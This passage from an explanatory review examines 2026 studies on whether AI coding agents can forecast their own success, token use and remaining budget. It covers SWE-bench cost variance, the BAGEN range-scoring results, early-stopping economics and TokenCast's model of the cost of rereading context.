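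Reasoning models are harder to forecast in this way. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes became less reliable as models reasoned for longer, although non-linear probes recovered part of the loss. On competition mathematics, the hidden states also contained information about two different kinds of difficulty. Linear probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard the questions were for people, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with how hard they were for the model. Difficulty for the model was still the better predictor of whether it would succeed. Using such forecasts to choose a model for each question matched the accuracy of the best single model on the MATH benchmark at 70% lower cost.

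In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained a probe to predict an agent's success from its hidden states at each action, averaged over a whole run. Across three small coding models and three kinds of task, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. The probe assesses a run after it ends, and Mammen and colleagues didn't compare it with asking the agent whether it had succeeded.

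*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) tests stated confidence, which had an AUROC of only 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified. A small model trained to imitate the agent reached 0.77 using only the text of the run, so a method can do much better than asking the agent even without access to its hidden states.

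## Asking coding agents what a task will cost in tokens

A customer would want to know the likely bill, as well as the chance of success, before paying for an agent to attempt a task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their token use and compared the forecasts with actual use.

The tasks were the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Barkan and colleagues used for their long tasks. Each problem is an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent's edits must pass tests that it can't see (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, all from 2025. Each model ran in the same agent software, OpenHands, and attempted every problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs.

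### Reading the same text again and again

An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. The security audit in Anthropic's documentation took three steps, but a coding run can take dozens. If each step adds about the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens read. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) gives an average of around 4 million tokens for a SWE-bench Verified task, most of them input. Bai and colleagues found that these tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem.

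To forecast the total, an agent has to predict how many steps it will take and how much text its tools will return. In one run that Bai and colleagues traced step by step, the cost of rereading old text rose steadily, while sudden jumps came from steps that brought in new text, such as opening a file or running the tests. A long file adds more to the total when the agent opens it early, because the model reads it again at every later step.

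Providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, because they can cache the results. When Bai and colleagues ran their experiments, a million GPT-5 tokens cost $10 as output, $1.25 as new input and $0.125 as cached input. Cached input was still the largest part of Sonnet 4.5's bill in every phase of the work, even with a discount like this, because there was so much of it.

How much each type of token adds to the bill depends on the model and the price list. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Anthropic now charges 2.5 to 5% of the normal input price for cached text on its newest models, compared with 10% on the others. A forecast of total tokens is therefore a poor guide to the bill unless it separates new input, cached input and output.

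### Twice the cost or thirty times

Across a model's four runs on a problem, the largest token count was on average about twice the smallest. Bai and colleagues also report that runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times. Summaries of the study tend to repeat the 30-fold figure, which is the extreme among thousands of comparisons. A customer should expect a difference much closer to twofold.

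Two later studies of other models are consistent with the twofold figure. Smékal repeated each setting 15 times and found a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so about two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve with that spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much. Trivedi and Schmitt ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each of their tasks, and the run with the most input tokens typically used around 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest.

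A 30-fold gap between four runs would almost never occur under that bell curve. Such gaps probably arise when the agent does something qualitatively different in some runs, such as giving up at once or getting stuck in a loop. Trivedi and Schmitt found a smaller gap, with ten runs of one task on the same code using between 1.4 and 10.6 million input tokens.

In both Bai's and Smékal's data, the tasks or settings with the highest average cost also varied the most from run to run. In Smékal's data, the variation grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so a job that usually costs $10 might vary by a few dollars, and a $1 job by a few dimes.

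The wording of the request also affects the cost. When Smékal cut a full task description down to a short user story, the average cost rose by 30%, and on one task it more than doubled. Costs varied about as much between repeated runs as before. A forecast therefore applies to one description of a task, and two engineers who describe the same bug differently may pay different amounts to have it fixed.

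### A forecast instead of a fix

Bai and colleagues collected the forecasts in separate sessions. They gave the same agent the same issue and code, but instructed it to estimate the tokens needed for a complete solution instead of writing one. The agent could search the repository, read files and run the existing tests. It then had to submit separate figures for input and output tokens, a breakdown by phase of work and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each model made three forecasts for each of the 500 problems.

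The agent made its forecast and fixed the code in separate sessions, so it never saw the estimate while working and couldn't treat it as a budget. The disadvantage is that the agent had to explore the repository twice.

The prompt included one worked example written by a person. In it, an agent looks into a version-comparison bug that affects many files and predicts 1,250,000 input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. The example gave the models a sense of scale, but their predictions might have stayed too close to its numbers.

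To check this, Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example. Most models then failed to follow the instruction to estimate, so only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave usable results. Their estimates were even lower, so the example had not caused the underestimation. The correlations between estimated and actual token use also fell, to between 0.12 and 0.21. Much of the models' modest success with the full prompt seems to have depended on seeing one plausible answer.

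### Low correlations and low estimates

The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variance in actual use. The three Sonnet models improved with each generation, while Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the others. Output was easier to predict than input for every model except Kimi K2, whose correlation of 0.38 was the highest for input.

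All eight models underestimated both input and output tokens. The error was largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached the millions. A single multiplier can't correct this kind of compression, which *AgentTime* measures with a log-log slope.

The models may have missed part of the input because they counted each file only once. The prompt defines input as all tokens sent to the model, but it doesn't mention that every call resends the history. *TokenCast* (2026), which adapts this prompt and also asks for estimates during the run, explains that retained text counts as new input when the model reads it again in a later request. Failing to count repeated input can't be the only problem, though, because the models also underestimated their output, which doesn't accumulate in this way.

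### Was there more to predict?

In Bai's data, the problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. A difference that large is hard to attribute to chance when repeated runs of the same problem typically differ by a factor of two. This suggests there is room to improve on the correlation of 0.39, which might be close to the best possible if token use were mostly random.

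*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) measured how much of the variation in token use comes from the task. Agents based on three models reviewed the same proposed code changes several times. Stable differences between the code changes accounted for more than 94% of the variance for two of the models and about 70% for the third. The highest correlation any forecast can have with a single run is the square root of this share, or about 0.97 and 0.83. This maximum may be lower for SWE-bench tasks, because reviewing code is a narrower job than fixing it.

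Smékal tested a forecaster on SWE-bench tasks. It learned from four tasks how cost changes with the task description and the model's effort setting, then predicted the cost of a fifth. Without cost data from the fifth task, its predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the costs of individual runs, and its typical error was 161%. After one trial run of that task at low effort, which cost 11 cents, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 36%. Ten trial runs reduced the error only to 25%.

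These figures are rough because they come from one model and five tasks, but they suggest that a SWE-bench task has a fairly stable cost that the models in Bai's study mostly failed to predict. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks in at least 98% of runs, so a customer who pays for a trial run to estimate the cost will usually have the solution already. Trial runs make more sense for a job that will run many times, or for deciding whether a more expensive setting is affordable.

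### The price of asking

The forecast also costs money, because the agent uses tokens to explore before it gives a number. The forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task for GPT-5.2, 32% for Sonnet 4.5, and under half for most of the eight models. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it cost more than twice as much as the task, so a customer who always asked for an estimate would pay over three times the normal bill.

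Spending more didn't lead to better forecasts. Neither of these two models had the highest correlation, and GPT-5.2 did moderately well at a small fraction of their cost. The agent was told to understand the task thoroughly and consider several solutions, which may have encouraged the spending, although it was also told to be efficient.

A forecast pays for itself only if it changes what the customer does. A customer who asks for one before every task has to avoid about a third of the usual spending to break even at Sonnet 4.5's price, and 6% at GPT-5.2's.

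### What people think is hard

A person who reads the issue and judges how hard it is might give a cheaper forecast. The SWE-bench Verified problems already have such ratings. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked software developers to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to understand the problem and write a solution. Of the 500 problems in the final set, 196 are rated at under 15 minutes and 45 at more than an hour.

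Bai and colleagues compared the ratings with actual token use by means of Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of tasks. Let C be the number of pairs in which the task with the higher rating also used more tokens, and D the number in which it used fewer. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The result was 0.32, which corresponds to agreement on 66% of pairs. Many problems share a rating, though, and if 0.32 includes the usual correction for ties, the orders agree on about 71% of pairs with different ratings. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour, and five of the 45 problems rated over an hour (11%) used fewer than the average problem rated under 15 minutes.

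The instructions told the developers to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. An agent starts without that knowledge, and Sonnet 4.5 spent 30% of its steps exploring the code. A one-line fix that would be quick for the imagined engineer can therefore take the agent many tokens.

The developers' ratings may predict token use no worse than the models' own forecasts do, though Bai and colleagues call the ratings a weak predictor. If the data followed a bell curve, a tau of 0.32 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.48. The comparison is loose because token counts are far from bell-shaped and the ratings were measured against averages over repeated runs, which are less noisy than single runs. The developers also had an advantage over the agents because they had studied the correct solution and its tests before rating the tasks.

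### Expensive runs and unsolved tasks

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Agents repeated views and edits of the same files much more often in the more expensive runs. On the 230 problems that every model solved, about half of the file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 were repeats. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which used fewer tokens, repeated file actions less often.

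Bai and colleagues interpret these repeats as inefficient searching. Some of the increase is expected, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to reopen a file, and going back to check an edit is often sensible. The experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt also suggests that repeats account for only part of the token use. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the same tasks on tidier and messier versions of the same software. On the tidier code, the agent returned to files it had already edited 34% less often, but used only 7% fewer input tokens.

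The models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems none of them solved than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognize an unsolvable task and stop, so they keep retrying and re-reading.

On many of these problems, the agent may have had no way to tell that it would fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue. Agents can't see the tests, so a correct fix would fail unless the agent happened to choose that name. Agents' higher token use on unsolved problems is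 therefore uncertain evidence that they don't know when to give up.

In the same audit, OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. An agent that remembers a fix may need less exploration, so runs on private code could use more tokens than these runs, and their token use could be harder to forecast from the task description.

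### Would a rough warning be good enough?

Bai and colleagues accept that the forecasts are too noisy for exact bills, but argue that they could still identify expensive tasks early, so that a provider could ask the user for approval first. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author, is less hopeful, telling Smith (2026) in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* that "agents are not capable of predicting their own token costs".

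The study doesn't test a warning system, but its correlations allow a rough estimate of how one would perform. Suppose a provider flags the 50 tasks out of 500 with the highest forecasts, and that forecasts and actual token use are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.39. The provider would catch about 13 of the 50 tasks that use the most tokens and miss the other 37, whereas flagging tasks at random would catch about 5. With a correlation of 0.2, it would catch about 9. Actual token use is more skewed than a normal distribution, so the real numbers could differ quite a bit.

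About three-quarters of the flagged tasks would cost more than the median, so some of the false alarms would still be useful. That may be acceptable for a provider that only wants to suggest a cheaper model or ask for a quick confirmation. It isn't enough for a customer who needs protection from the occasional enormous bill, because most of those bills would come from unflagged tasks.

The provider would also have to set the warning threshold relative to the model's other forecasts. A rule such as "ask me before using more than 5 million tokens" would rarely trigger, because the models' input forecasts stay low even for tasks that use far more than that. To know which forecasts are high for a particular model, the provider needs records of that model's earlier forecasts on similar work.

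## Re-estimating the remaining budget at every turn

The models that Bai and colleagues tested had to forecast a task's token use before starting it. An agent learns much more as it works, such as whether the bug is where it expected or whether the tests keep failing, so a forecast made halfway through should be better. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this by asking five models for a new forecast after every turn (one round of reasoning, acting and reading the result). The models gave a range instead of a single number, and could answer "impossible" if they no longer expected to finish within the budget.

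### Replaying a finished run

Lin and colleagues first let the agent finish the whole task and recorded every turn, the resources it used and the final result. Then, for every turn except the last, they showed the same model the record up to the end of that turn and asked how much more it would need to finish. A run of T turns therefore gives T − 1 forecasts, and the rest of the recorded run shows the actual amount for each.

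For tasks measured in tokens, the prompt gives the number of turns completed, the tokens used in each, and the limit for the whole task. The model first judges whether it can finish within the limit. If it judges that it can, it estimates the minimum and maximum number of tokens it still needs. It is instructed to make this range as narrow as possible while still including the true number.

The forecasts are made outside the live run because making them uses tokens, which would be mixed in with the tokens used for the task. As in *AgentTime*, this separation also keeps the agent from adjusting its work to match its own forecast. But the experiment doesn't show how an agent would behave if it made these forecasts while working.

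*BAGEN* counts each piece of text once, so overlooking repeated input can't explain any underestimates here, as it may for Bai and colleagues' models.

The four environments differ greatly in scale. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck, has a limit of 2,500 tokens for the whole run. Search-R1, in which the agent answers questions by running searches, has a limit of 3,500 tokens. Both limits are tiny compared with real agent work. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only 1.78 turns per Search-R1 question, so its results there are based on 87 forecasts from 128 runs. The SWE-bench runs are much longer, with up to 160 turns each. Lin and colleagues collected 64 of these runs per model and scored a sample of 512 forecasts.

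In the fourth environment, Warehouse, the agent manages stock and cash for a simulated electronics distributor over about five months. The model forecasts money, time and storage space instead of tokens. The agent tries to make as much money as possible, so a run has no natural success or failure. Lin and colleagues therefore paired each finished run with a cash target and three resource limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

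All five models ran with reasoning turned off or set to low, and no response could exceed 800 tokens. The same models might forecast differently when they reason at length.

### Scoring a range

The score applies to runs that succeeded. If R is the actual remaining cost and the forecast is a range from a to b, then

score = max(0, 1 − (b − a)/R) if a ≤ R ≤ b, and 0 otherwise

Suppose 1,000 tokens remain. The range 800 to 1,300 contains the true figure and is 500 wide, so it scores 1 − 500/1,000 = 0.5. The range 400 to 900 is just as wide but doesn't contain the true figure, so it scores 0. The range 400 to 1,600 contains the true figure but scores 0 because its width, 1,200, is more than the 1,000 tokens that remain. Answering "impossible" on a run that succeeds also scores 0.

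The prompt doesn't specify a confidence level, so there is no target, such as 90%, to compare the coverage with. The score also gives an advantage to narrow ranges over reliable ones. Suppose the remaining cost is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens, and the forecaster knows this. The highest-scoring range runs from about 960 to 1,500. It contains the true figure only 54% of the time but scores 0.30 on average. A range from 600 to 1,500 would contain it 90% of the time but score only 0.14. A forecaster can therefore score best with coverage of about half, although such ranges would be poor for a customer who wants a safe upper limit.

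### Task success and forecast accuracy

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved and its hit rate. The hit rate is how often, in successful runs, the forecast range contained the amount of budget the model went on to use.

| Model | SWE-bench: solved | SWE-bench: hit rate | Search-R1: solved | Search-R1: hit rate | Sokoban: solved | Sokoban: hit rate | Warehouse: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
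| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 75.8% | 23.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 71.1% | 36.5% | 51.6% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 39.1% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 68.0% | 21.4% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Opus solved the most SWE-bench tasks, but its ranges missed the remaining budget more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved fewer tasks and had the highest hit rate. Wider ranges hit more often, so the hit rate alone doesn't show which model's ranges were better, and the published average rewards don't settle it either. Gemini's average reward on Sokoban is 0.313 with a hit rate of 8.8%. Under the score above, a hit is worth at most 1, so that hit rate could give an average of at most 0.088, and the reward column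 must include something else.

Lin and colleagues score the feasibility judgements separately, using macro-F1. For the answer "impossible", precision P is the share of those answers that were right, and recall Q is the share of failing cases that the model called impossible. F1 is 2PQ/(P + Q), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "impossible" and "feasible". When half the cases are feasible, a model that always gives the same answer gets 33.3%. Both Claude models got exactly 33.3% on their first forecasts in Warehouse, so each probably gave the same answer for every run. Over all turns in Warehouse, the five models scored 61 to 67%.

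A model can be good at detecting failure and still be poor at estimating how much budget it has left to use. In Sokoban, Gemini had the highest F1 for detecting failure of any model in any environment, 79.9%, but fewer than one in ten of its ranges for the remaining budget were right.

*BAGEN* reports a correlation of about 0.35 as evidence that doing a task and forecasting its cost are separate abilities. But it gives this number for three different pairs of quantities: task success and hit rate, task success and feasibility F1, and hit rate and feasibility F1. The published results fit the last pair best, with a correlation of 0.33 across all twenty combinations of model and environment. That pair compares two kinds of forecast and doesn't involve task success.

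Task success has a correlation of 0.44 with hit rate and 0.45 with feasibility F1. These figures are based on only fifteen combinations, because Warehouse has no success rate, so the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.75. The model rankings in the table are better evidence that the strongest agent isn't necessarily the best forecaster.

### Why the estimates miss

Lin and colleagues consider four explanations for the errors: the models lack the necessary reasoning ability, they are optimistic by default, they fail to update their estimates, or they recognize failure too late. Optimism and late recognition describe the errors, so finding them doesn't reveal the cause.

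When a range missed, it was more often too low than too high for all twenty combinations and at every stage of the run (though one figure caption says this of "most" models). The two Claude models came closest to missing equally in both directions, while Gemini and Qwen leaned furthest towards underestimation. Lin and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more optimistic, but Gemini fits this conclusion poorly, since it solved as many SWE-bench tasks as Sonnet.

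The count of misses appears to include failed runs, where the "remaining cost" is whatever the agent spent before it failed. An agent that expects to finish soon but keeps working until it hits the limit has misjudged both its chance of success and its cost. Part of the cost bias may therefore be the same overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found when they asked models directly about success.

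To test whether models update their estimates, Lin and colleagues compared the feasibility F1 of the first forecasts with that of all forecasts. The F1 for all forecasts was higher in 14 of the 20 combinations. Gemini's score on Sokoban rose from 40.0% to 61.9%, while Qwen's on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the estimates change during a run but do not always become more accurate.

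Longer runs contribute more forecasts, which changes the mix of cases and weakens this comparison. Sonnet's F1 on Search-R1 was 37.9% at the first turn and 33.3% over all turns, even though its answers hardly changed and only one of its 102 forecasts was "impossible". Comparing early and late forecasts for the same runs would avoid this problem.

A model could also produce a sensible-looking range by extending the cost so far in a straight line. Lin and colleagues tested this in Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed. If C is the cost after k of T turns, the straight-line forecast of the remaining cost is

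(C/k) · T − C

A simple baseline assumes that the average rate so far will continue, so after $200,000 of spending in 4 of 12 turns, it forecasts another $400,000. The models usually beat this baseline at forecasting storage use, especially early on, but often not at forecasting money. The baseline is easy to beat on storage because the warehouse starts empty and the first goods take about two turns to arrive, so a straight line through those turns predicts almost no stock for the rest of the run. *BAGEN* has no such baseline for tokens, so it is unclear how much the token forecasts add to the list of past token use in the prompt.

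The models recognized failure late, which is the finding most relevant to an overseer. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of these judgments may have been reasonable, since a run that failed could have succeeded with a different continuation. Lin and colleagues recorded only one continuation per run, so they can't tell which failed runs still had a chance of success.

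When a model is late to answer "impossible", signs of failure may have been available earlier. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of agents with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In a crafting game and a simulated shop, the probes could predict failure from the first round. A scorer that used only the agents' visible behaviour took two or three more rounds to reach its best accuracy, which the probes had already matched or exceeded. These agents were much smaller than the models in *BAGEN* and did different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

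### Stopping at the first "impossible"

The simplest use of these forecasts is to end a run the first time the model answers "impossible". When Lin and colleagues simulated this policy on the recorded runs, it saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The savings can be this large despite late recognition because one "impossible" is enough to end a run, even if the model would have answered "feasible" again a turn later. They also vary greatly between environments, as the table of tokens saved in failed runs shows.

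| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 27.9% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 28.2% |

GPT's overall saving of 64.1% comes mostly from Warehouse, where a "failed" run is one that missed a target Lin and colleagues set after the run, so the agent hadn't been aiming for it. The result shows that the model can often predict from a partial record that a business will miss a given goal, which is different from an agent detecting that its own attempt is going badly.

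Warehouse also accounts for 545 of the 562 false alarms, meaning "impossible" answers on runs that succeeded. GPT gave 176 of those in Warehouse. Each run there has ten forecasts, so GPT's false alarms must come from at least 18 of its 64 successful runs. The policy would therefore have ended at least 28% of those runs, a much larger share than the average over all environments suggests.

The published false-alarm rates of 2.2 to 6.6% are also too low. Lin and colleagues define them as a share of the forecasts on successful runs, but they seem to have divided by all forecasts. Qwen solved only about 9 of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, in runs averaging 11 turns, yet the denominator of its false-alarm rate there is 1,038 forecasts. In Warehouse, where half the runs succeeded, the correct rates would be about twice the published ones.

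The SWE-bench results are more encouraging. Four of the five models saved 20 to 51% of the tokens in failed runs with no false alarms. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs, and the 512 forecasts per model are a sample, so a live system that requested a forecast after every turn would have more chances both to stop a failing run early and to stop a good one by mistake.

### What the forecasts would cost

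The savings in *BAGEN* don't subtract the cost of the forecasts. To make one, the model has to read the history again, so asking after every turn could roughly double the input tokens, before any discount for cached text. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when stopping early is still worthwhile. Let g be the share of the original cost that stopping saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original cost, and r the share of successful runs that the policy stops by mistake. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of

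(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This is below 1 only if g > m + r, so the savings must exceed the monitoring overhead plus the share of lost successes.

Liang and colleagues tested the condition on coding agents by asking separate models to estimate the chance that a run would fail. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, stopping runs early saved 16.0% of the original cost, but monitoring added 44.9%. Early stopping also ended 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. Each solved task therefore cost (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043) = 1.347 times as much as without monitoring, an increase of about 35%.

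Opus 5 separated failures from successes better than any other monitor in the study, so its loss came from its price. On SWE-bench Pro, where tasks cost more, the same monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 26.5%. These costs don't carry over directly to *BAGEN*, because the monitors read only the last three steps and reasoned at high effort, while the models in *BAGEN* read the whole record and reasoned little.

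The formula still shows that forecasts can use only a small share of all tokens before they cancel the savings. In *BAGEN*, Opus 4.7 saved 29.1% of the tokens in failed SWE-bench runs. If failed runs used 40% of all tokens, that would be about 12% of the total, and the forecasts would have to use less than that even with no false alarms. Asking for a forecast every fifth turn would use fewer tokens, though it would catch some failures later.

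A simpler rule might save nearly as much. Failed runs tend to be long, so an operator can stop any run that passes a certain number of steps. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set such a limit so that it stopped about 5% of successful runs, and it saved 11.4% of all tokens for one coding agent. A small monitor trained on past runs saved 20.4% at the same setting. *BAGEN* doesn't compare its policy with a step limit.

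Running out of budget is also different from being unable to solve the task. Liang and colleagues object that a budget-based policy can stop a run that would have succeeded a little later. Whether that is a mistake depends on the user. Someone with a fixed allowance may want the run to stop, while someone who mainly needs the bug fixed would rather be asked for more tokens.

### Training a model to forecast its budget

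Lin and colleagues also tried to train Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than the five in the main test, to forecast better. They used an easier version of Sokoban, with one box on a 6×6 grid. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce correct answers, used 794 examples, and the test set had 380 positions, half of them feasible.

Before training, the model's feasibility judgements were right 25.5% of the time, while always answering "impossible" would have been right 50% of the time. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed the right output format.

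The rise doesn't prove that, because the 794 examples could also have taught the model what failing runs look like in this puzzle, such as how many tokens they have used by a given turn. Testing a simple classifier that uses only those token counts would show how much of the 90% requires any understanding of the position.

The predicted ranges for remaining token use improved less. The untrained model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on example ranges that extended 10% either side of the true figure raised this to about 26%. Coverage reached 90 to 97% when the example ranges extended 1,000 tokens either side, but a range that wide is nearly useless when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens.

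Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning gave a better compromise. Applied to a model fine-tuned on ranges of 30% either side, it raised coverage from 37% to 47% and cut the median error of the range's midpoint from 54% to 28% of the remaining budget. The 47% is the highest figure for this combination of methods on Sokoban, although *BAGEN* presents it as a cap on interval coverage. The same approach reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% for money in Warehouse.

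The training reward also depended on more than coverage. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, and a range that contained the true figure earned up to 1.8, with less for wider ranges. The Sokoban model with the highest average reward gave ranges that were right only 28% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to a lack of reasoning ability, but some could be due to chance. Restarting each position several times, as Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues did with reasoning traces, would show how precise a range could be.

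Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning on worked examples mostly failed. In two attempts, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. In another, it learned to judge feasibility, and was right 90.5% of the time, but it gave single numbers instead of ranges.

Training worked worst on SWE-bench, the task closest to commercial use. The trained model's feasibility judgements were right 28.9% of the time, and none of its ranges contained the true value. The skill also transferred poorly between tasks. When Lin and colleagues trained models on Sokoban and tested them on Search-R1, or the reverse, the models kept only 17 to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task.

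Like L1, an agent can learn to stay within a budget without learning to forecast how much it will use. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters to use simulated apps by writing code. The agent saw its total and remaining budget after every turn, and most of the reward schemes tested penalized going over budget. Agents trained with budget-aware rewards completed more tasks within budget, even with budget sizes that weren't in the training data. Agents trained only to succeed did worse, although they saw the same budget information.

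Forecasts can also help train other agents. In *DeltaTTG*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recorded runs from many different agents. The model estimates whether a run will succeed and, if so, how many tokens the agent still has to write. They then trained a new agent, giving more of the credit for a successful run to the actions that lowered the token estimate most. An action that lowers the estimate from 1,200 tokens to 900 counts as 300 tokens of progress.

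A constant bias doesn't change the difference between two estimates. If every estimate were 400 tokens too low, the two figures would be 800 and 500, and the difference would still be 300. Compared with a standard method that credits every action in a run equally, using this difference raised the average score across three benchmarks by 5.7 points for one small agent and 7.2 for another.

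## Self-prediction against a forecaster trained on past runs

When an agent misjudges how many tokens it still needs, either the run was hard to predict or the agent forecast it badly. Testing an outside forecaster on the same runs can help show which. *TokenCast*, published in September 2026, compares such a forecaster with other methods, including an adapted version of the self-prediction method that Bai and colleagues used. The forecaster, also called TokenCast, learns from records of finished runs and never queries a language model.

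The study covers 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks. The models are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. SWE-bench Verified supplies 144 of the tasks. The other 96 are split equally among search questions, multiple-choice questions and questions about long documents. Every model attempted every task at least twice in each of two agent programs. The forecaster never trained on a task it was tested on. It trained on only two-fifths of the tasks at a time, about 58 from SWE-bench and 13 from each of the other sets.

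### Four points in a run

TokenCast makes forecasts at four points in a run. A call is one request to the model together with its response.

| Point | What it forecasts | What has just become known |
|---|---|---|
| Task start | All tokens in the run | The task description |
| Call start | All tokens in the current call | The exact length of the input |
| During a call | All tokens in the current call | The text written so far |
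| After each call | All tokens still to come in the run | The call's cost and any tool results |

Forecasting a single call is relatively easy because the input makes up nearly all of the cost and its length is known when the call starts. A GPT-5.4 call on SWE-bench uses about 20,000 tokens, and every method in the study misses by fewer than 100. Errors that small hardly affect the bill, so the forecasts that matter to a customer are those made at the start of the task and after each call.

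### The cost of rereading

TokenCast describes any stretch of consecutive calls, called a segment, with three numbers. The number of calls is n, and g is how much longer the input has become by the end of the segment. The third, b, is whatever the segment costs beyond resending its starting input with every call. If the starting input has L tokens, the segment's total cost is

C = nL + b

Now suppose segment B follows segment A. B starts with L + g_A tokens of input, so the two costs are

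C_A = n_A·L + b_A

C_B = n_B·(L + g_A) + b_B

and their sum is

C_A + C_B = (n_A + n_B)·L + b_A + b_B + n_B·g_A

The joined segment therefore has n_A + n_B calls, and its input grows by g_A + g_B. Its extra cost is b_A + b_B plus a new term, n_B·g_A, because every call in B rereads the text that A added.

For example, an agent with 20,000 tokens of context opens an 8,000-token file and then makes ten more calls. Each of the ten calls reads the file, which adds 10 × 8,000 = 80,000 input tokens. If those calls also add 30,000 other tokens in total, the whole run uses 11 × 20,000 + 30,000 + 80,000 = 330,000 tokens, ignoring the few tokens the agent writes to open the file. If the agent had opened the file just before its last call, the file would have added only 8,000 tokens.

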